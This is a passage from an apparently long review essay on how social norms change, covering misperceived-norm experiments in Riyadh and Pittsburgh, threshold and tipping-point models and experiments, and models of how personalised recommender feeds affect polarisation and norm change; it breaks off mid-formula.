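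A ruling of this kind is hard for a personalised feed to hide. Even if a hundred people each read a differently slanted article about it, they all know that the court has ruled and that the others must have heard. The same is true of elections and disasters. The loss of shared exposure should therefore do most damage to challenges that produce no such event, including most challenges to everyday customs, which no court or electorate decides.

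Common knowledge of a ruling does not guarantee that people will accept it. A separate study found that anti-gay bias in the United States declined more sharply in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. Inverse reports that in the 15 states that had not legalised it before the Supreme Court ruled, bias had been falling but rose after the ruling. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, suspects that the backlash has since faded. People in those states had learned what a court in Washington approved of, but little about what their neighbours thought.

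### Telling Saudi men what their neighbours thought

If a norm survives because people misjudge one another's views, privately telling them what the others think might be enough to change it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this in Riyadh, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives took jobs. They brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in groups of 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew half of the others in the room. Answering anonymously on their phones, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men guessed, on average, that 63 per cent of the others would agree, even though the closest guess in each session won a prize.

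Half of the men, chosen at random, then saw a chart on their own phones with the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the chart, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. The whole increase came from men who had not overestimated the others' support, among whom the chart raised sign-ups from 21 to 34 per cent.

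The effect was still present three to five months later, when the team reached 381 of the men by telephone. Among the wives of men who had seen the chart, 16 per cent had applied for a job outside the home and 6 per cent had been interviewed for one, compared with 6 per cent and 1 per cent of the other wives. Employment outside the home was 9 per cent against 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The men who had seen the chart still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support, at 57 per cent against 44.

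Bursztyn and colleagues also worked with a survey company that was hiring about 300 women to do a day of interviews. The women could telephone people from home or earn 20 per cent more by interviewing them in shopping malls. Telling some of the women that 82 per cent of young married Saudi men supported women's right to work outside the home raised the share who chose the malls from 18 to 33 per cent. Each woman received this information individually from an employer rather than through a public broadcast.

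The men's mistake apparently lasted because they did not discuss the subject. In a later survey of 703 men, those who very rarely discussed it with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 percentage points on average, while those who discussed it very often underestimated it by only 4. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that fear of disapproval could produce the same pattern, since a man who thinks everyone else is conservative will avoid the topic.

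The correction could reveal only so much. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University, largely confirms that people underestimate support for women's employment, but finds markedly different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family. A man may be right to believe both that his neighbours would allow women to work and that they would think less of a working mother.

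### Two true facts about Pittsburgh

The same method can weaken a norm that many people value. In 2018, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020, *From Extreme to Mainstream*) recruited 1,600 people online from the Pittsburgh area. In the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area and Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city. Half of the participants read about Trump's local win and half about Clinton's. The researchers then offered each participant a dollar to authorise a donation, at no cost to the participant, to an organisation that campaigns for much less immigration. They promised some participants anonymity and gave others reason to think that people from their area would see their choice on a website.

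Among those who had read that Clinton won, 30 per cent authorised the donation in private and 20 per cent in public, which suggests that about a third of the willing donors were embarrassed to be seen. Among those who had read that Trump won, 31 per cent authorised it in private and 33 per cent in public. This group was no more hostile to immigration in private, but it showed no sign of embarrassment. Its average estimate of the share of Pittsburgh voters with anti-immigrant views was also higher, at 50 per cent compared with 43. The experiment cannot show whether reading about Trump's win weakened the stigma or reading about Clinton's strengthened it, although an earlier experiment around the 2016 election suggests the former.

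Other people's reactions changed too. In a follow-up, Bursztyn and colleagues asked about 1,800 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and one of the Pittsburgh donors. They gave more to someone who had donated publicly in an area Trump had won, perhaps because they thought he was giving in to local pressure.

Both statements about Pittsburgh were true. A recommender could have shown one to half of a city and the other to the rest without showing anyone a false statement, but neighbours would then hold different views of what the city tolerated, and neither half would know what the other had read. If a loudspeaker had broadcast one of the statements, everyone would at least have heard the same misleading fact, and someone could have publicly mentioned the other.

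### When a private message can replace a broadcast

The Saudi and Mexican studies both gave people private information about a norm, but only the Saudi study found a response. The kind of information probably accounts for much of the difference. The characters in the soap opera claimed that people in Quialana rejected violence, and a listener alone with a CD had no particular reason to believe them. The men in Riyadh had direct evidence, because they saw a chart counting the answers that men from their own part of the city had given a few minutes earlier. A broadcast also gives people evidence about their neighbours, though indirectly, because they can watch who listens and who nods.

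The experiments also measured different things. The Saudi chart raised sign-ups by 9 percentage points, and an effect of that size on Arias's petition would be well within the range that the CD results allow. The chart was also not quite as private as the CD. Each man looked at it on his own phone, but he was sitting among 29 others taking the same survey and may have assumed that they were seeing the same figure. The women recruited by the survey company were not sitting in a group like this, so their response is better evidence that a message can work without an audience.

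Publishing a count of private opinion helps only where hidden support already exists. Most Saudi men agreed with women's right to work before anyone told them that others did too. Arias did not establish how many people in Quialana privately rejected violence before the programme. If they were a minority, an accurate chart would have shown them that they were outnumbered. Early campaigners for women's suffrage would have gained nothing from an accurate opinion poll, because they still had to persuade most women. Campaigners in that position need to change minds first, and a recommender that finds the most persuadable people might help them more than a message broadcast to everyone.

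Somebody also has to gather the true figures and have a reason to share them. Researchers in Riyadh gathered and shared them. A social media company could run anonymous polls and show each user how people in her town answered, but users would have to trust the company's numbers, and the Pittsburgh experiment shows how much the choice of numbers matters.

Finally, each man in Riyadh could sign up his wife without waiting for his neighbours to do the same. He needed to know only that they would not think badly of him. The households in Bicchieri's village without latrines have to act together, so each would want to know that the others had received the same message and meant to act on it. None of these experiments shows that separate private messages can assure people of that.

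## How large a minority can overturn a norm?

Some households will build a latrine only if enough others do. Sociologists and economists have estimated how many people must break with a norm before the rest follow, first with models and then with experiments. Their estimates range from 0.3 per cent of a population to about 40 per cent. Much of the difference comes from what people lose by switching, whom they meet and what they expect of one another. A recommender could affect at least the last two.

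### A crowd of 100 people

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter and the riot would end there.

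The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does. His model also applies to strikes, walking out of a dull lecture and the use of birth control in Korean villages, where a woman might wait until enough of her neighbours had tried it.

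The general rule is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

where *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose thresholds are *x* or lower. If 60 per cent have joined, everyone with a threshold of up to 60 per cent joins next, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The average threshold says little about where that will be. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation was just under 12.2, about six people joined. When it was slightly larger, nearly everyone did.

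People also pay more attention to some participants than to others. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined a riot, and a man with a threshold of 50 per cent counts each friend twice. If he has 20 friends there and 15 of them have joined, he counts 15 × 2 + 33 = 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so he joins. Friendships can also stop a riot. When Granovetter added them to the crowd in which all 100 people would have joined, the most common result in his simulations was a single rioter. Small changes in who sees whom can therefore decide the outcome, even if nobody's views change.

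The way a population divides into audiences can also affect whether a minority overturns a norm. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody willing to go first. Another 14 per cent will contain one such person but nobody willing to go second. In about half of the crowds, then, at most one person will act, although all the crowds come from the same city.

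This fragility depends partly on the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a probability of joining instead,

1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*))),

where *T* is the person's threshold, *L* is the percentage who have joined and *m* sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With *m* at 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45 per cent chance of joining when only one person has. The gap that ended the riot is now easy to cross, and most of the unpredictability disappears. Chance can also start a movement in a group that has no natural leader. These effects grow with the size of the group, so a single missing person matters more in a village or a small online community than in a country.

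### A quarter of the group

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a tipping point in real groups. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random, showed both the same photograph of a face and asked each to type a name for it. Each person earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. People saw only their partner's answer, but every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept to it whatever others did. People who keep to a new norm in this way are called a committed minority.

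In five groups, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members, and all five kept the old name. By the last round, only 6 per cent of the other participants in those groups were using the new one. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and most members adopted the new name in all five. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had just one more confederate than the group that didn't.

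Centola and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people use the name they have heard most often in their last 12 encounters, a rule that correctly predicts about 80 per cent of participants' choices. Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, analysed the same model mathematically. Let *C* be the committed share of the group and *r* the share of encounters in which people hear the new name. Let Φ(*r*) be the chance that someone has heard the new name in most of her last 12 encounters, counting ties as half. Their analysis implies that the group settles where

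*r* = *C* + (1 − *C*) × Φ(*r*).

If 20 per cent are committed, everyone else hears the new name in a fifth of encounters, but only about 1 per cent of them will have heard it in most of their last 12. Their switching raises *r* to just over 21 per cent, where it stays. If 30 per cent are committed, about 8 per cent of the others switch, which raises *r* to 35 per cent. More people then switch, raising *r* to 41 per cent, then 49 per cent, and so on until the old name disappears. The new name takes over only if *C* exceeds about 24.2 per cent.

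The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a norm depends on how many encounters people remember. If they remember 100, the minority has to reach about 40 per cent. If they remember only one, Wyse and Foxall show that any committed minority eventually wins, because ordinary members convert one another equally often in both directions, while committed members convert people in only one. Preferences matter too. If people like the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10 per cent is enough.

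Nobody in Centola and colleagues' experiment lost anything by changing names once their partners had changed. Ye and Zino give a similar example from Spanish, in which most writers spelled the adverb for "only" as *sólo* for almost a century and went back to *solo* in the 2010s. Names and spellings are conventions, like the side of the road people drive on, whereas a woman who stops going to family weddings may have to deal with her relatives' anger for years. The researchers also recruited the people who pushed for the new name, and those people had no such penalty to fear. Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal figure, and they suggest studying tipping points online, where governments already pay people to pose as ordinary users.

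### When the first to switch pays for it

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, made it expensive to switch away from a norm. They divided 1,020 students at a laboratory in San Diego into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, a computer paired people at random and each person chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. Then people's earnings changed, one person at a time and at random, until everyone would earn more from green. Two partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group were choosing the other colour, so the first person to choose green paid the most.

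Let *b* be the extra earnings from one's preferred colour, *p* the largest possible penalty and *q* the share of people choosing green. If the penalty grows in proportion to the number choosing the other colour, someone who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *q* and then loses *p*(1 − *q*). Someone who chooses blue meets a green partner with probability *q* and then loses *pq*. For a person who prefers green, choosing it pays better once

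*b* > *p*(1 − *q*)² − *pq*² = *p*(1 − 2*q*), which means *q* > 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*.

The tipping point falls as the benefit of change grows relative to the penalty. The researchers ran nine versions of the experiment with six groups in each.

| Version | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
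| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 |
| Public information on what most people in other groups preferred | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller group | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for early leaders of change | 43% | 3 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 |

In the baseline groups, everyone ended up preferring green and would have gained if all had switched, but the groups stayed with blue. The researchers had told everyone how preferences would change, so false beliefs do not explain this. When participants set the penalty themselves, they tended to raise it over time. Andreoni and colleagues think the participants wanted to avoid the costs of a transition. People who had just paid a large penalty were also especially likely to raise it for others. A harmful norm can therefore persist because the people it harms punish those who break it.

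The poll made a large difference, although people could already work out that most of the group must prefer green. It may have helped because each person now expected others to act on their preferences. In the published version of the study, Andreoni and colleagues conclude that policies that give people a common understanding of the benefits of change help them abandon harmful norms. With faster news, by contrast, fewer people tried to start a change than in the baseline, apparently because they quickly saw that most others were still choosing blue. Live counts of likes could discourage the first critics of a custom in the same way.

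With only six groups in each version, the difference between three groups switching and five could easily be chance. The contrast between low and high tipping points is much clearer, and a threshold model correctly predicted outcomes in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions. The stakes were small, since participants earned an average of $36.10 per session and did not have to live among the people who had penalised them.

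### Populations that disagree

By the end of the San Diego experiment everyone wanted the same thing, which is seldom true of a contested norm. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, modelled female genital cutting, which many families practise partly so that their daughters can marry. If every family would stop once 20 per cent of families had, a campaign that persuaded 25 per cent could rely on social influence to change the rest. But families differ in how many others must stop before they will, because some worry about the health risks while others believe that cutting makes girls morally upright. Suppose a campaign persuades 25 families in 100, another 25 will stop once 20 have, and the remaining 50 will not stop until 70 have. Change then halts at 50, although every family is influenced by what others do.

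A population like this may have no tipping point. Efferson and colleagues found that in most of their simulations, families' initial thresholds mattered far more than the campaign's size or choice of targets. They also doubt that a place where the two practices already coexist is ready to tip. People there meet neighbours every day who choose differently, so if social influence were going to lead everyone to the same practice, it would probably have done so already.

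Efferson and colleagues show that starting with the families most open to change, as campaigners often do, is usually the worst way to set off a wider shift, because it leaves the more resistant families to social influence. Targeting the most resistant families would work better if they responded, but in a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities they were the least likely to do so. Targeting a random sample was the most reliable choice. This weakens the case for recommenders that find the most persuadable people. Such systems may change more minds directly, but the people they reach would have followed others anyway.

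Homophily is the tendency to associate with people like oneself. In these simulations, a little homophily helps a campaign that reaches only about 10 per cent of families, because the new practice can take hold in one cluster before it spreads. Stronger homophily tends to keep the practice in that cluster. A random sample then does better because it places some converts in each cluster.

Some people also keep a custom because outsiders oppose it. In 1956 a council of local male leaders in the Meru district of Kenya, whom many saw as pawns of the colonial authorities, banned female genital cutting. Over the next three years thousands of people defied the ban, and some girls cut one another with razor blades. When Efferson and colleagues changed their model so that people wanted to differ from another group, the two groups often settled on opposite customs.

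In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues tested how group identity affects a change of norm, in an experiment around the 2020 US elections. Participants had an incentive to coordinate their choices, and once they had established a norm, the researchers pressed them to adopt another. Some groups chose between options with neutral labels and others between options marked with partisan political images. The images did not affect what anyone could earn, but they obstructed the move to the new norm. A working paper on the experiment, *Group Identities Make Fragile Tipping Points* (2022), calls the differences "extreme". A feed could unintentionally give a norm a similar partisan association if most of the posts a person sees in its favour come from supporters of a party she opposes.

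### Why some estimates are far below a quarter

Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, collect estimates of the minority needed to change a convention. Studies of women in corporate leadership suggest 30 or 40 per cent, while an analysis of changes in written English and Spanish suggests that 0.3 per cent can be enough. The paper explains some of this range with a model in which people talk in groups and can know two names for the same thing. A speaker uses one of the names she knows. If all the listeners know it, everyone in the group drops the other name with probability β. If some do not, they learn it.

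Iacopini and colleagues ran the model on records of who met whom among 327 people at a French high school. A single committed person replaced the old name in 95 per cent of simulations when β was about 0.34, but the old name survived when β was 1, so that every possible agreement took effect. Reluctance to settle on one name helps the minority because the new name stays in use alongside the old one, but if β is too low, neither name takes over. Very small or very large groups favour the minority more than those in between.

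This model fits slang better than wedding customs. People can switch between an old word and a new one without penalty, but someone who has only partly given up a custom may still face the full penalty for breaking it.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates committed members who sometimes swap places with a neighbour. Ordinary members stay in one place unless a committed member swaps with them, and they adopt whichever behaviour has been more common among their neighbours, counting both the present and a remembered period. If committed members never move, they need to be about 25 per cent of the population to overturn the norm. Even a little movement cuts this to roughly 10 per cent, because the same few people reach one neighbourhood after another.

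Shymanski and colleagues tested 432 combinations of settings. The minority needed to overturn a norm tended to be smaller when people moved around more (a correlation of −0.69) or more time was available (−0.53), and slightly larger when people had longer memories (0.15). Whether the network was a regular grid or included long-distance links made little difference (−0.08). Given enough time, the minority nearly always won. But the people in this model have no preferences and never punish anyone, and the committed members never give up. Footbinding survived official opposition for centuries, so a model in which change is almost inevitable must leave out much of what keeps real norms in place.

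Shymanski and colleagues report that Ashery and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in groups of AI language models, which formed conventions among themselves that committed minorities could overturn. Shymanski and colleagues add that such models still behave inconsistently in social simulations, so these results are weak evidence about people.

### What a personalised feed could change

In the naming and colour experiments, the computer paired people at random, so each person's encounters were a fair sample of the group. A feed chooses what its users see, and they may mistake its selection for a fair sample. In the naming model, people respond to how often they encounter the new name, whatever its real share. If 20 per cent of a group were committed to the new name, they would be too few to succeed when people met at random. But if a feed showed those people to everyone else in 30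 per cent of encounters, the name would spread as if 30 per cent were committed. A feed could also preserve the old name by showing a committed 30 per cent in only 20 per cent of encounters.

A feed also changes who encounters whom. In the terms of Shymanski and colleagues' model, a recommender makes a few critics of a custom mobile if it shows them to one community after another, and immobile if it shows them only to sympathisers. Reaching more communities does not always help the critics, because in a complex contagion they may convince nobody if they are spread too thinly.

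People's expectations of one another can change even if nobody's preferences do. In Andreoni and colleagues' model, a person switches when the share of others who have switched reaches

0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × *b*/*p*,

where γ is the number of rounds by which she thinks her own switch will bring the change forward. In the baseline groups, *b*/*p* was about 0.14. Someone who thinks that her switch will make no difference waits for 43 per cent of the others. If she thinks it will save three rounds, she waits for only 22 per cent, and if she thinks it will save seven, she is willing to go first. A feed full of sympathisers could easily give someone that kind of confidence.

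But her confidence may not be enough to bring others along. When Andreoni and colleagues offered a reward to early leaders of change, a band of leaders formed in all six groups, but three groups still failed to switch. The reward did nothing for people who were slightly less willing to go first. A recommender that encourages committed critics of a norm but never shows them to the people who would join next could leave the same gap that stopped Granovetter's riot.

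## What models predict when each person sees a different feed

Suppose 10 people in a community of 100 follow a new norm, and each of the others will join once at least 3 in 10 of the posts they see show it. A uniform feed gives everyone a fair sample of what the community does, so the norm appears in 1 post in 10 and nobody joins. A personalised feed could show it in 5 posts in 10 to the 20 non-followers whose profiles suggest they are most sympathetic to it, and in 1 in 10 to the other 70. Those 20 would join, making 30 followers.

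The outcome depends on what the feed does next. If it goes back to showing everyone a fair sample, the norm appears in 3 posts in 10 and the remaining 70 people join. If it keeps sorting, and the 70 still see the norm in 1 post in 10, the change stops at 30 people. If the feed had gone back to a fair sample earlier, when only 15 of the 20 had joined, everyone would have seen the norm in 2.5 posts in 10. Nobody new would have joined, and some of the 15 might have given up the norm.

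In this example, personalisation helps the norm if it is temporary and blocks it if it is permanent. But no company switches sorting on and off in this way. Real feeds form a feedback loop with their users. Researchers have built several models of this loop, which reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about how the feed chooses posts.

### A feed built on each person's own past

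The simplest of these models starts from the voter model, in which each person holds one of two opinions and occasionally copies someone chosen at random. In any finite population, chance alone eventually brings everyone to the same opinion. *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information* (De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano, 2020) adds a personal feed for each person. At each update, a person copies their feed with probability λ and a random other person with probability 1 − λ.

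The feed depends only on her own history. It shows her opinion A with probability

*c*ⁿ / (1 + *c*ⁿ),

where *n* is the number of turns she has ended holding A minus the number she has ended holding B, and *c* sets how fast the feed learns. If *c* is 2 and she has held A for three more turns than B, the feed shows her A with probability 8/9. At the start *n* is 0, so the feed shows either opinion with equal probability.

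For a feed that learns fast, De Marzo and colleagues calculated the size above which a population can no longer reach agreement. It is

*N* = (1 − λ)² / λ⁶

if λ is below one half, and 1/λ⁴ otherwise. The limit falls steeply as people give their feeds more weight.

| Weight on the personal feed (λ) | Largest population likely to agree |
|---|---|
| 5% | 58 million |
| 10% | 810,000 |
| 20% | 10,000 |
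| 30% | 670 |
| 50% | 16 |

By the same formula, a population of eight billion could not agree if feeds had a weight of more than about 2.2 per cent.

The case of λ = 20 per cent shows why size matters. After about 1/λ² = 25 turns each, most people's feeds have settled on one opinion. Consider someone whose feed has settled on B when A is more popular. Other people pull her towards A with a strength of (1 − λ)*m*, where *m* is A's lead, the difference between the two shares. Her feed pulls her back with a strength of λ. She will go over to A only if

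*m* > λ/(1 − λ) = 0.25,

which means that A must lead by at least 62.5 per cent to 37.5. If the lead is smaller, both camps last for ever.

So far, only chance has given A a lead, and chance produces smaller leads in larger groups. After 25 turns the lead is at most about 25/√*N*. Among 10,000 people that is 0.25, which is just enough, but among a million it is 0.025, a tenth of what A needs. In smaller groups a weak personal feed speeds up agreement, because once most feeds lean the same way they all push in that direction.

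Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano (2022), in *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model*, extended the model to more than two opinions. Here the feed shows each person the opinion she has held most often. With *M* opinions and a much larger population *N*, the feed prevents consensus once its weight exceeds about 2/(*M*⁵*N*)^(1/8). For 20 opinions and a million people, that is about 5 per cent. The threshold shrinks towards zero as the population grows, so in a large enough population even very weak personalisation prevents consensus. But it shrinks slowly, and with a billion people it is still about 2 per cent.

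These simulations start from an even split, but a new norm does not. If 10 per cent of people follow the new norm and their feeds have already settled on it, the old norm leads by 0.8. By the same inequality, the new norm survives only if λ/(1 − λ) is greater than 0.8, which means a weight of more than about 44 per cent. Personalisation that strong would prevent the dissenters from being absorbed, but it would also prevent them from winning over anyone whose feed had settled on the old norm. The model therefore gives some support to both sides, since it predicts a society with many surviving minorities and few completed changes of norm.

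The feed in this model can only repeat what a person already thinks, which makes it cruder than any real feed. It could not have identified the 20 sympathisers in the community of 100, because they had never followed the new norm.

### Ranking posts from friends

A feed can also choose among posts that other people have written. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2018) simulates 100,000 users, each with a fixed set of friends and one of two opinions, A or B. When a user becomes active, she posts her opinion and looks at a timeline of up to 20 posts. She then adopts A with a probability equal to A's share of the timeline. Perra and Rocha filled the timelines in four ways: at random, oldest posts first, newest first, or those matching the user's current opinion first.

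When half of the users started with each opinion, none of these rules changed the overall shares. When only 20 per cent started with A, that share held steady under the three rules that ignored the user's opinion. Under the matching rule it fell to between 6 and 9 per cent, depending on the shape of the network.

An example shows how the matching rule hurts a minority. Suppose each user has 25 posts waiting, 5 for A and 20 for B, and the timeline has room for 20. A supporter of B sees 20 posts for B and cannot change her mind. A supporter of A sees all 5 posts for A, but the other 15 are for B, so she has a 75 per cent chance of switching. Under random selection, each supporter of B would have a 20 per cent chance of switching and each supporter of A an 80 per cent chance. Because B has four times as many supporters, the numbers switching each way would balance. Under the matching rule, nobody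 switches to A, while the chance of switching to B falls only from 80 to 75 per cent.

The minority never disappeared, even when it started with 1 per cent of users. If a user's friends tended to be friends with one another, supporters of A survived in pockets where most people agreed with them. Such pockets were about a hundred times as common at the end of the simulation as at the start.

Perra and Rocha then had the platform promote opinion A by replacing a tenth of the posts in every timeline with posts for A. Even when A started with 20 per cent of users, it usually had a majority within 150 steps, and almost everyone held it by step 500. If a share *p* of users hold A, a random timeline shows A in 0.1 + 0.9*p* of its posts. The share holding B therefore shrinks by about a tenth each time everyone updates, and nothing raises it again. When the platform replaced only one post in 20, the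 matching rule slowed A's spread, particularly where groups of like-minded friends helped one another keep their opinion.

This resembles the effect of a committed minority, except that the platform reaches every user at once. The speed is hard to believe because the simulated users don't resist. Perra and Rocha acknowledge that real people may need repeated exposure before they switch, trust some friends more than others, and may stop following people they disagree with.

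### Learning from similar users

Many commercial recommenders use collaborative filtering, which means that a person's recommendations depend on what people with similar records have chosen. Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization*, modelled a system of this kind. The probability that user *u* next clicks on item *i* is the sum, over all users *v*, of

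[*s*(*u*,*v*)^α / Σ *s*(*u*,*w*)^α] × [*r*(*v*,*i*)^β / Σ *r*(*v*,*j*)^β].

Here *s*(*u*,*v*) measures how similar two users' records are, and *r*(*v*,*i*) is the number of times *v* has clicked on *i*. The first sum runs over all users *w* and the second over all items *j*. The number α sets how strongly the system favours similar users, and β sets how strongly it favours what those users click on most. Standard collaborative filtering sets both to 1.

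If a user has clicked on one song six times and another three times, and β is the exponent applied to those counts, her record favours the first song by 2 to 1 when β is 1, 4 to 1 when β is 2, and about 1.4 to 1 when β is 0.5. Small leads grow until each user clicks on only one item when β is above 1, but they fade and people click at random when it is below 1.

If β is above 1, the outcome depends on α. When α is low, everybody's clicks affect everybody's recommendations, and the whole population ends up with the same item. When α is high, people split into groups, each with its own item. At the extreme, each user's recommendations draw only on her own record, much as in the voter model with a personal feed. Collaborative filtering can therefore lead to agreement or to lasting division, depending on settings that a company could change.

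Bellina and colleagues found a narrow range of settings in their model, between random clicking and division, where recommendations are personal but do not trap people. They also report that the model reproduces the behaviour of users of the music site last.fm, making it one of the few recommender models linked to real records. But people rarely have to justify playing an unfashionable song to their relatives, as they may when they break a social norm, and in the model nobody gains or loses anything by choosing what others choose.

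Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, studied a single user and a recommender that learned which of two opposing articles she clicked on. In most of their simulations, the user ended with a more extreme opinion than she began with. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, built on this with many users and a feed like TikTok's. Users can like, dislike or ignore each item. The system combines each user's past reactions and watching time with the item's popularity among everyone else.

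In Davidson and Ye's simulations, populations that started out neutral were the most likely to polarise, while those already polarised did not polarise further. Giving more weight to viral content reduced polarisation. Because many people see the same viral video, this result supports those who regret the loss of shared exposure. But the mechanism differs from the one Chwe described, because the video changes each viewer's opinion separately and would work just as well if every viewer thought she was the only one watching.

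The size of personalisation's effect varies between models. In *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, Belkin and Madsen found that personalisation caused a small but significant increase in polarisation, even when simulated users weighed evidence rationally. Polarisation does not always stop norms from changing, as Sunstein granted.

### One message for everyone or a different one for each person

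Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, compare broadcasting with targeting directly. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the platform wants everyone to reach 1. In each round, a person's new opinion is

*a* × (average opinion of her contacts) + (1 − *a*) × *u* × e^(−α(*u* − *x*)²).

Here *x* is her present opinion and *u* is the opinion the platform recommends. In this model α measures how sharply she discounts recommendations far from her own view, and *a* is the weight she gives to her contacts.

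In the broadcast version, everyone gets the same recommendation in every round. If α is 4, a mild broadcast at 0.5 brings everybody to 0.5. A broadcast above about 0.78 can have two results, depending on where the population starts. For a broadcast at 0.9, the formula implies that a population in agreement will end at 0.9 if it starts above about 0.55, and near 0.05 if it starts lower. In the second case, the stronger broadcast leaves people further from the target than the milder one would.

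In the targeted version, the platform sends each person the recommendation that will move her furthest, which is

*x*/2 + √(*x*²/4 + 1/(2α)),

up to a maximum of 1. With α at 4, someone at 0 gets a recommendation of 0.35, and someone at 0.5 gets 0.68. Each recommendation is somewhat ahead of the person's present view, and everybody reaches the target from any starting point. If the platform does not know how sharply people discount distant views, it can assume the sharpest plausible discounting. It will still succeed, though it may take longer.

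This is weaker support for personalisation than it looks, because the comparison changes two things at once. The targeted recommendations differ between people and also become bolder over time, while the broadcast stays the same. A broadcaster could instead start at 0.5, wait until everyone was close to 0.5, and then raise the message step by step. Once everyone held nearly the same view, the best personal recommendation would be nearly the same for all of them, so by the model's formula the broadcast would reach the target too. Gradual change seems to matter more here than personal treatment.

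The harm done by a strong broadcast also depends on how the formula treats rejected messages. When a recommendation is so far from a person's view that she rejects it, its term falls to almost zero, which draws her towards a neutral opinion. If rejected messages had no effect, a strong broadcast might persuade nobody, but it would not move anyone back towards neutral. The model also leaves out any extra influence a broadcast may gain from being public, which seemed to matter for the loudspeaker in San Bartolomé Quialana.

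### When people choose their own company

In the models so far, people keep the same contacts or meet others at random. In real life, people also drop friends and make new ones, and they tend to choose people like themselves (homophily). Sociologists call this selection, as distinct from influence, in which people become more like the friends they already have.

Steglich (2018), in *Why echo chambers form and network interventions fail*, used records of friendship and smoking among 245 pupils at one school to estimate that their friendships changed more than twice as fast as their smoking. The pupils preferred friends whose smoking resembled their own, and they also adjusted their smoking to match their friends'. Steglich then simulated the school with friendships changing at zero, one, two or three times the real rate, and with the preference for similar friends at zero, half, one or two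 times its real strength. He treated fast change and a strong preference as a rough picture of online life, where people can add or drop a contact in seconds and a recommender suggests more people like those they already follow.

At the real strength of preference, the speed at which friendships changed made little difference. Faster change mixed the pupils up when the preference was weaker and sorted them into groups that behaved alike when it was stronger. The school seemed close to a tipping point, so Steglich argues that even slight amplification by a recommender could divide people sharply when contacts change quickly. This is his reply to studies that found algorithms had a small effect compared with users' own choices. Those studies looked only at online data, so they could not compare online life with a world without recommenders.

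He then looked at peer-led campaigns, which train a few popular people to spread a new behaviour. His simulations fixed the smoking of the most popular 15 per cent of pupils at a chosen level and measured how far the others followed. They followed less when friendships changed faster and when pupils more strongly preferred similar friends. Pupils unlike the popular ones drifted away before the popular ones could influence them. A woman who gives up family weddings could lose touch with her aunts in the same way, before any of them had reconsidered.

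Steglich's evidence on selection comes from real pupils, but he simulated the effect of a recommender by doubling a preference, so that result depends on whether real algorithms do something similar. He also concedes that popular accounts online tend to stay popular, which would make campaigns they lead less fragile than his simulations suggest.

### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models give each person a single opinion or choice, so they leave out people's expectations of one another and any difference between what someone does and what they privately think. *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (Raineri, Ye and Zino, 2026) describes a model that separates actions from opinions. The model contains no recommender, but it shows what a recommender could miss.

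In this model a person adopts the new norm if

λ × (average action of others) + [2β/(β + 1)] × (average opinion of others)

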